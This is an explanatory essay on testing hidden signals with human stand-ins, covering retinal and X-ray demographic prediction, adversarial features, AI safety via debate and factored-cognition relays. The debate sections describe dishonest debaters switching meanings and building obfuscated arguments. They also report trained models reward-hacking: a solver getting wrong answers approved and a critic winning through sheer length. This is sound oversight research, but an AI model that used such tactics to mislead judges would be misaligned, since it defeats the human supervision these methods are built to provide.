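A neural network can tell a patient's sex almost perfectly from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. If a team had tested for this signal by asking eye doctors to guess, the doctors would have scored at about chance and the team would have given up on it. Nobody would reject a brain recording because an untrained person can't read it, but that mistake would be easier to make with retinal photographs because eye doctors study them every day.

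Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, a US service that screens for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. On 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS, the AUC (area under the ROC curve) for sex was 0.97, meaning that, given one man's eye and one woman's, the network would pick out the man's 97 percent of the time. Its estimates of age in the UK Biobank group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age. It was much weaker on smoking (AUC 0.71), and on body mass index it barely did better than guessing the average.

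Poplin and colleagues didn't test whether doctors could tell a patient's sex from the images. Ophthalmologists only described which areas of the eye the networks seemed to rely on. For sex, this was mainly the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. It was reasonable to assume that doctors couldn't tell, since they already know their patients' sex and never get feedback on a guess.

Later networks were less accurate. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93, and 78.6 percent accuracy at a different hospital. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 for a mixed group of clinic patients. The photographs contain information about sex, but how much of it a network extracts depends on the patients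 and the amount of training data.

### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, did test people, and then taught them. They first trained a network on only about 3,300 photographs, then studied images of what it responded to and identified 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of these appeared in 100 new photographs, and five of the nine appeared again in another 400. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

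Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs then looked at 100 pairs of them, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and picked the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 percent of the time and the others 52.0 percent, neither significantly better than chance. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On a second test without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 percent and the others 66.2 percent.

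The AUC measures how often a network would pick the man's eye correctly from a pair, so people's scores can be compared with the networks', though the photographs were not all the same. Delavari's network had an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from one source and 0.66 on those from another, so the trained people did about as well as the network that had supplied their cues. The answer to each pair has an entropy of 1 bit. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information about that answer, which is almost zero for people before training, 0.07 bits after it, and 0.81 bits for Poplin's network. The test failed before training and succeeded after fifteen minutes of it, but people still extracted only a small part of the information.

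The scores before training may also contain information that the averages don't show. People who guess on 100 pairs will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The ophthalmologists' scores had a standard deviation of 6.5 and the non-experts' 8.0, and the second figure would be very unlikely if everyone was guessing. Perhaps some people had noticed a real difference but didn't know which sex it went with, so some scored above chance and others below. Someone who is wrong 65 percent of the time has found as much information in the images as someone who is right 65 percent of the time, and needs only a little feedback to use it.

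It's unclear which part of the training helped, because no group got only the presentation or only the practice pairs. The five differences are small. A perfect judge using only the largest, in the number of branching points, would get about 58 percent of pairs right. Using all five, the judge would get only about 65 percent, even if the differences were unrelated, which they surely aren't. People who scored 66 percent may have learned something from the practice pairs that the presentation didn't mention, or the test photographs may have shown the differences more clearly than average.

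### Race in X-rays

The second finding is that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays from a total of about 209,000 patients. AUCs for identifying Asian, Black and White patients were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other two. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96 when they used the whole scan) and mammograms (0.81).

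The evidence that radiologists can't identify a patient's race from medical images was weak at first. Gichoya and colleagues refer to a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that it is almost impossible, but report no test of it. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model directly with board-certified radiologists and found that the model captured significantly more demographic information, such as race. As the retinal study shows, radiologists might improve with practice.

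Gichoya and colleagues looked for simple explanations of how networks could identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's list of diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together gave 0.65. Networks did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. A network trained on data with diseases balanced across races did worse, at 0.75, but balancing may have left it with fewer images to learn from.

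The researchers then degraded the images to see what information the networks needed. The figures for the nine squares come from an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). They measure how well a network distinguished White patients from all others.

| Chest X-ray given to the network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.96 |
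| Any one of nine squares blanked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| One square only, from the top row | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| One square only, from the bottom row | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |

In the first four rows, the researchers trained new networks on the altered images, so the scores reflect how much information was left. They added noise and blur only to the test images. The lower scores for noise and blur may partly be because a network trained on clean images performs poorly on damaged ones, even if the information is still there.

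The most surprising results came from filtering and shrinking the images. One filter removed broad shapes and kept fine detail. Networks trained on the filtered images still did well even when the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the images were X-rays. Networks also did better than chance on images shrunk to four by four pixels, which have no fine detail. The images probably contain several cues, so removing one leaves the others.

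This makes the networks hard to supervise. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a diagnostic model used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images couldn't tell.

### Bodies, scanners and datasets

A network that predicts race from medical images might be recognising how a hospital takes its images rather than anything about the patient's body. If Black and White patients tended to go to different hospitals with different scanners, the scanner's style would predict race. The dataset would then contain real information about race, and the mutual information between image and race would be high. But that information would be useless to someone studying anatomy, and it would disappear once the hospitals bought the same scanner.

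Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still worked when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between scanners can't fully explain the results for chest X-rays. The networks also worked on other collections, which is reassuring, but the hospitals were all in the United States. If staff there tend to position or expose patients of different races differently, a network could use those differences at every hospital.

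Later studies narrowed down some of the cues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each image to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which removed all its structure. A model could still identify race from the counts. Shades of grey depend on both the body and the exposure, so this result doesn't show which of them matters. In a 2025 study of heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks relied mostly on fat under the skin and on image artefacts. They remained accurate when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and did worse when the images showed little besides the heart.

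Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported in 2022 that networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and did so poorly at other institutions, apparently because they relied on other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data. The dataset's make-up therefore explains much of the ultrasound result, and image artefacts may explain some of the MRI result. For chest X-rays, *AI alignment in medical imaging* said in 2026 that the exact mechanisms remain unclear.

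Researchers can sometimes make a hidden cue visible. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained an image generator to exaggerate, one at a time, the features a classifier responded to. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed the results. A model that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye responded to eye makeup, presumably because women wear more of it and are more often anaemic. Someone who ignored the makeup because it isn't a sign of anaemia could fail at the task and wrongly conclude that the photographs couldn't predict low haemoglobin.

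### Features that people do not perceive

Practice helped people with retinal images, but some features may be too faint for people to learn to see with any amount of practice. The best-known evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, images changed so slightly that people don't notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes work because they alter "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse.

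In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, say, a dog, changed it slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set this way, which would look full of mistakes to a person, and trained a new network only on that set. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It could not have learned what cats look like from pictures that showed dogs, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns also present in real photographs of cats.

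In one version, the new labels were random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label. In another, the labels followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat, so a network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats. The new network still learned enough from the hidden patterns to classify ordinary photographs.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did better than chance on most of the images. So people may perceive some of the patterns in these images without thinking of them as relevant, and a test that uses people in place of an algorithm can fail because the people are asked the wrong question. It's unclear how far this applies to the faintest changes, because there are many ways of making adversarial images.

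*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", exploit a weakness in one particular network and don't use any predictive feature of the data. So fooling a network with an invisible change doesn't by itself show that people are missing information. The stronger evidence is that a new network can learn from the changes and then classify ordinary images.

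### What to check before abandoning a signal

The easiest response to a failed test is to train the readers. In the music-player example, they could watch 50 clips with the listeners' ratings, guess the ratings of another 50 with feedback, and then take the test again. The experimenter should look at each reader's score separately, including any well below chance. Recruiting experts may not help if the task is new to them too, as it was to the ophthalmologists.

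But a network had already revealed what Delavari's participants should look for, and these readers would lack that advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex. The skill normally takes long experience, but novices who were told about one distinguishing feature quickly matched the professionals. The hard part was finding the feature, and readers with only 50 labelled clips might not find the one they need.

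Researchers can search for cues that nobody has noticed by measuring features of the images. Yamashita and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, measured colours, angles and shapes in retinal photographs of 112 people and combined the useful measurements to identify sex with 77.9 percent accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because they tried about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for multiple comparisons. Delavari and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the differences they found between the sexes again on new photographs. The difference in the number of vessel branches shrank from 1.07 standard deviations in the first set to 0.27 in the second, and four of the nine differences failed to replicate.

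The team can also train a model on a modest dataset, which takes more labelled examples than training readers does but far fewer than Poplin's 1.8 million photographs. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, combined ten networks to reach an AUC of 0.72 for sex with 1,746 training images. This is far below Poplin's 0.97 but enough to show that the images contain information about sex. If such a model fails, it may have had too few examples, just as people guessing the next word have seen far less text than a language model has.

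If the model succeeds, the team still has to find out what it learned. Delavari and colleagues trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance. This check catches mistakes in the testing procedure, but a network that recognises the camera would still pass if the camera correlates with the right answer. A better check is to test the model on data from another hospital or, in the music company's case, from other listeners and other cameras. If the model fails there, it may have learned only quirks of the first dataset, and the readers who saw nothing may not have missed anything useful.

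## Human debaters in place of AI debaters

Training can reward answers that merely sound right, so an AI system that answers hard questions may mislead its supervisor. *Debate* is an oversight method for supervisors who know less than the system they supervise. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, then the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the winner earns reward. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best way to win.

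A debate might settle questions that the judge couldn't check alone. Suppose one debater gives a wrong result for a calculation of a million steps. The honest debater asks for the intermediate result halfway through. At least one half of the calculation must contain a mistake, so the honest debater picks a half that does and asks for the result at its midpoint. After 20 rounds the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised debate, where the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can only make quick checks can get right answers to problems far too large to work through.

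In a stand-in test of debate, the transcript is the signal, the right answer is the target and the judge is the reader. The finished system also has a human judge, so in the test people replace only the AI debaters, who produce the signal. A high score for the judge therefore shows only that transcripts by these debaters contain information about the right answer. Better liars might produce transcripts that contain much less.

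### A Wizard of Oz study without the secrecy

Language models of the time couldn't hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people as both debaters and the judge. They called this a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique in which the replacements aren't secret. They wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If experimenters picked debaters at random, the honest ones might win simply because the others had never learned to lie well. The debaters should therefore practise against each other, and the experimenters should keep those who win most often.

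Some of their requirements for a fair task are obvious. The experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some of what they say. If only the debaters have seen a coin land, for example, one will say heads and the other tails, and the judge can't tell from the transcript who is right. The full argument for the right answer must also be too long for one debater to write out, since otherwise the opponent would make no difference.

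Human debaters should also show no *tells*, signs of lying that a machine wouldn't show, such as a change in tone of voice or a longer pause before replying. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these. Irving and Askell acknowledged that their requirements conflict. For example, experts who know enough to debate a real question may have practised only telling the truth about it.

They had tried two kinds of debate informally. In the first, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. One debater tells the truth about which it is and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles to point things out, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that can't be a lie. In the published example, the honest debater points out a dog's floppy ear, and the liar says that part of it is a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that there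 are bricks where the cat's head would have to be, and the liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater then marks a spot where, if that were true, the edge of the bricks would have to show. The whole spot is one colour, and the liar resigns.

The honest debater won most of these games, but Irving and Askell didn't treat that as strong evidence. A judge could ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. Human liars would struggle to invent details that fast, but a machine might not.

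In the second kind, experts in theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson. One question was whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. To reduce tells, the debaters wrote a transcript with little input from the layperson, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater didn't know about and so never corrected.

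In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. This judge and everyone who later read the transcript correctly identified the honest debater. One debate proves very little, and Irving and Askell didn't present it as data. But the earlier failure had revealed a practical problem with finished transcripts. They hide the debaters' tells, but they also prevent the honest debater from finding out what the judge has misunderstood.

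### Physics debates at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI ran many more debates between people in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. They mostly used short, confusing questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

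In the early debates, people wrote whatever they liked in short messages. Liars ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with new questions. Debates often failed even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then introduced rounds. Each debater makes a short argument of a few claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

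The liars responded by using ambiguous terms. In one debate, a liar argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If "iceberg" includes the air, the spill would follow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar switched between the two meanings depending on which part the honest debater attacked, and it was hard for the honest debater to explain the trick to the judge in 250 characters.

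The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the other debater will attack later, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. Because people, unlike software, can't be copied, the team suggested that human debaters go back to the earlier point and replay the debate, or question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

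Cross-examination seemed to help, but the next problem was harder. Barnes and Christiano call it the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. A liar can build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can find. For example, simple tests prove that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A liar who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which.

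Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But they also give a general recipe. To defend a false statement F, the liar picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50 percent likely, and claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. The liar then defends each claim with two more in the same way, and repeats this for every new claim. After ten such steps there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

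The method of halving a calculation no longer works, because the honest debater doesn't know which half contains the mistake. The debate follows one path through the argument and ends at a single claim. Even if the judge checks that claim perfectly, the check exposes the liar about once in a thousand debates, and it never finds an error in a sound argument. If half of all arguments are sound and half are built this way, the check provides only about 0.0005 bits of information about which kind the judge is seeing. The honest debater can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a liar can say the same about a sound argument.

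Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out had about 30 claims each before they were half finished. A judge who is 99 percent sure of each of 60 independent claims can be only 55 percent sure that all of them are true, so the judge can't easily trust a long honest argument either.

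AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the same weakness in existing forms of debate that break a problem into parts, where answering a liar's strategy can take far more computation than carrying it out. Prover-estimator debate, a theoretical protocol from 2025, is designed to avoid this. Its guarantee assumes that small errors in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer, which may not be true of many real questions.

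### Reading comprehension: two failures and a success

The OpenAI debates were good for finding problems, but the write-ups don't report how often judges were right. Later experiments measured this with multiple-choice questions, whose answers were known, about long stories.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. The writers produced 2,944 short arguments, half for right answers and half for tempting wrong ones, each with up to three quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. Then 194 people acted as judges, with 90 seconds for each question. They had access to only the story in one condition, to the story and the quotations for both answers in another, and to the story, quotations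 and arguments in the third. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further.

The two writers had worked independently, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added rebuttals and used only the best 16 of 32 judges, who had up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges with only the story and quotations were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent, and abstained on the rest. Judges who also had the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent. The difference wasn't statistically significant. When the scoring encouraged people to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure, both groups gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one.

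A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate did help. They used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Because liars often took longer to write, the judge saw each debater's latest speech only after both had finished.

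For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser who had read the story and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers call this *consultancy*. They also ran both versions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Each of the two answers was equally likely to be right, so the target's entropy is 1 bit, and Fano's inequality gives the floors in the last column:

| Who argued | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Floor on information |
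|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 bits |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.24 bits |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.28 bits |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over a human adviser is only just significant (p = .04). The researchers also added the single-adviser condition partway through the study, and the mix of participants changed over those months.

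Each judge's score was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once and answered fifty-fifty would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 with a single human adviser, and the adviser score would still be below −1 without the penalty. Judges with an adviser were right 74 percent of the time, but they were so confident when wrong that answering fifty-fifty would have scored better.

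It's hard to say why debate worked here and not for Parrish and colleagues, because so much changed at once. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, so the arguments had to add something to what they could already find. Michael and colleagues' judges had no source but the debate, and in 91 percent of debates their first estimate was between 45 and 55 percent. They also judged practised debaters, could ask questions, and learned the right answer after each debate.

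Michael and colleagues also compared debate with a weaker alternative, a single adviser who lied half the time. Quotations chosen to support both answers are a stronger alternative, and had been enough to help Parrish's judges. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw only the debaters' quotations, so the arguments may again have added little. The amount of quoted text can't explain the result, since advisers revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average and debaters only 3.5 percent. The choice of passages might, because a lying adviser has no reason to quote the one that settles the question. In 52 percent of the mistaken judgments with one adviser, the adviser was lying and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them.

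### Language models as debaters

The debates with GPT-4 were no better than consultations with it. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did, repeated itself and didn't respond well to its opponent. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent).

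Michael and colleagues predicted that more skilful debaters would make debate work better and consultancy work worse. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) provided early support for the first part, using better models. Language models argued about text that the judge couldn't see, and human judges were more accurate and better calibrated with debate than with a single consultant. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

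*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that when models learned to debate by playing against themselves, judges were right 65.7 percent of the time on harder questions, compared with 56.7 percent when they read one adviser. With two advisers who argued for different answers but didn't respond to each other, accuracy was 62.0 percent. On easier questions, it was 82.2 percent with two advisers and 82.5 percent with debate. Debates with one turn were as useful as debates with two. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals added little, as Parrish and colleagues had found with people.

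Parrish's judges, who could open the story, gained nothing from arguments, and similar results have appeared with language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and report that when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Irving and Askell's requirement that debaters know more than the judge therefore seems to apply to machines as well.

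Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinions, but people often have opinions before they judge a claim. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views, 8.6 percent of judgments changed from right to wrong after an AI debate, compared with 22.9 percent after consulting a single AI adviser.

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics before judges chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 50 percent. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 is within the range that guessing could produce. Fano's inequality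 gives a lower bound of about 0.02 bits of information about the correct answer. Unlike Michael and colleagues' judges, these judges had no genuine quotations to rely on, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

A debater can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use jargon, contain logical fallacies or dwell on an early impression. The rewrites shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The real effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the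 opponent couldn't point out a newly added fallacy.

The 2018 proposal calls for training the debaters against a judge, but none of these human-judge experiments from 2025 and 2026 did so. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a weaker language model as the judge. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a second copy argued that the solution was wrong. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong solutions approved, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent.

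In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words per critique prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated points fully. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

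### Whether people lie well enough

Irving and Askell worried most that experiments with people would make a method look safe when it wasn't. A person may lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying, while a trained system may have no such difficulty. If only the dishonest side is weak, the honest side can win even if the method doesn't favor honesty. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have fooled the judges. They couldn't settle this by reading the transcripts, because they would have had to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

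The 2023 results with GPT-4 didn't support this worry, because GPT-4 was a much worse liar than the students, but the 2026 training runs did. In those runs, the critic learned to win nearly every debate with a trick that human debaters couldn't have used, because their experiments limited the length of every turn. The trick exploited a language model, and it's unclear how well it would work on people. The 84 percent accuracy that judges reached with student debaters therefore doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in debates between trained systems.

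Judges may also treat machines differently from people. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to a system they think knows more than they do. A judge who knows the debaters are students may be more sceptical than one who believes they are superhuman, so debate could look safer than it is even if people imitated the machine's arguments perfectly.

A dishonest debater's win is better evidence than a judge's correct decision. If a person can defend a false answer by switching between two meanings of "iceberg", a trained system could learn to do it too. One such win is enough to show that the rules have a weakness, just as one person who reads a signal well is enough to show that it contains information. Irving and Askell similarly thought that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, since they expected the problem to get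 harder as AI systems improve.

A lie can also win because the honest debater argued badly. In 46 percent of the mistaken judgments in Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence well. The P and BPP debate might have gone differently if the honest debater had asked how the judge understood the question. A more capable honest AI debater might not make these mistakes.

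More capable debaters on both sides wouldn't obviously solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A better honest debater might find the flaw in a particular argument about an iceberg, but an equally capable liar could build the next one from statements neither can settle. This reasoning doesn't depend on how well people lie, but the human debates added evidence that someone can construct such arguments in ordinary language, about real physics questions, without making a judge suspicious. It is still uncertain how reliably people can do this. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the team replied that it hadn't tested this systematically, and that people might not be naturally good at the strategy anyway.

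## People as the separate steps of a divided question

In most debate experiments one judge reads the whole transcript, so the argument can only be as long as one person can follow. *Factored cognition* removes that limit by splitting a hard question into smaller ones and giving each to a person who sees little or nothing of the rest. That person answers the smaller question or splits it again, and the answers go back up until someone can answer the original question.

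Each person stands in for one call to an AI model. Developers can collect many examples of what people do in ten minutes and train a model to imitate them, but they can't collect many examples of ten years of work. If short pieces of work can be combined into longer work, thousands of calls to such a model might answer questions that no single person could, and a supervisor could still read every message that passes between the calls.

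The hypothesis is that short, isolated contributions contain enough information to rebuild a good answer. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, call a subtask self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the wider context. For example, a person working on one piece of a physics problem needn't know that it involves physics. When people take the algorithm's place to test this hypothesis, the signal is what they write down for each other, and the target is the right answer.

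### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a non-profit research lab, ran a series of experiments to test this. One of the first was a relay from September to November 2018. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. After ten minutes the player had to stop, and someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer.

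The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The low score of four out of 40 may partly reflect how thinly the players were spread. A slightly earlier count by Ought (2018) gives 281 turns, an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns. Many relays therefore stopped before even a programmer working alone would have finished.

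The study had no control group of people working alone. Without a rigorous comparison, Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient. Some volunteers couldn't have solved these problems under any conditions, which makes it even harder to attribute any failures to the ten-minute turns.

The individual relays are more informative than the total. Players solved one problem, Prize Strings, in three turns. On another, they made 13 attempts and got an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million, which still counted as unsolved. The longest relay involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that no player found in their ten-minute turn.

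One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That task is self-contained in Goldhaber and Evans's sense, but finding a bug usually isn't, because it requires understanding both the problem and the code.

The relay didn't force anyone to split the problem, and every player could read all of it. Ought tested dividing questions into separate pieces with a web app called Mosaic, in seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. Participants mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that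 the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. The extra time might be worthwhile for a question that nobody can answer alone, but one person could answer these.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and that splitting up any interesting task had produced enormous trees of subtasks.

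The first checking experiments resembled debates. Two experts had read an album review, and one of them was trying to trick the judge, who could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge used the same method to decide which expert's reply was honest. These trees of questions also grew too large. On one of them, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict.

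For its next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used much smaller arguments about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert:

1. An expert, who worked for Ought, read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true, or at least 90 percent likely to be false.
2. The expert built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. It consisted of a few subclaims with quotes from the review to support each one.
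3. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was.
5. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

The last rule makes errors compound. Suppose a true claim rests on five sound steps, and the verdict on each step is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With 20 steps it is 12 percent.

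These errors help false claims much less. An argument with one flawed step out of five gets through only when the judges miss the flaw and approve the other four steps, which happens about 7 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴). So as arguments get longer, this rule errs mostly by rejecting true claims.

Using several judges per step helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 97 percent of the time, and the five-step argument then passes 87 percent of the time. But extra judges don't help if a step misleads everyone in the same way.

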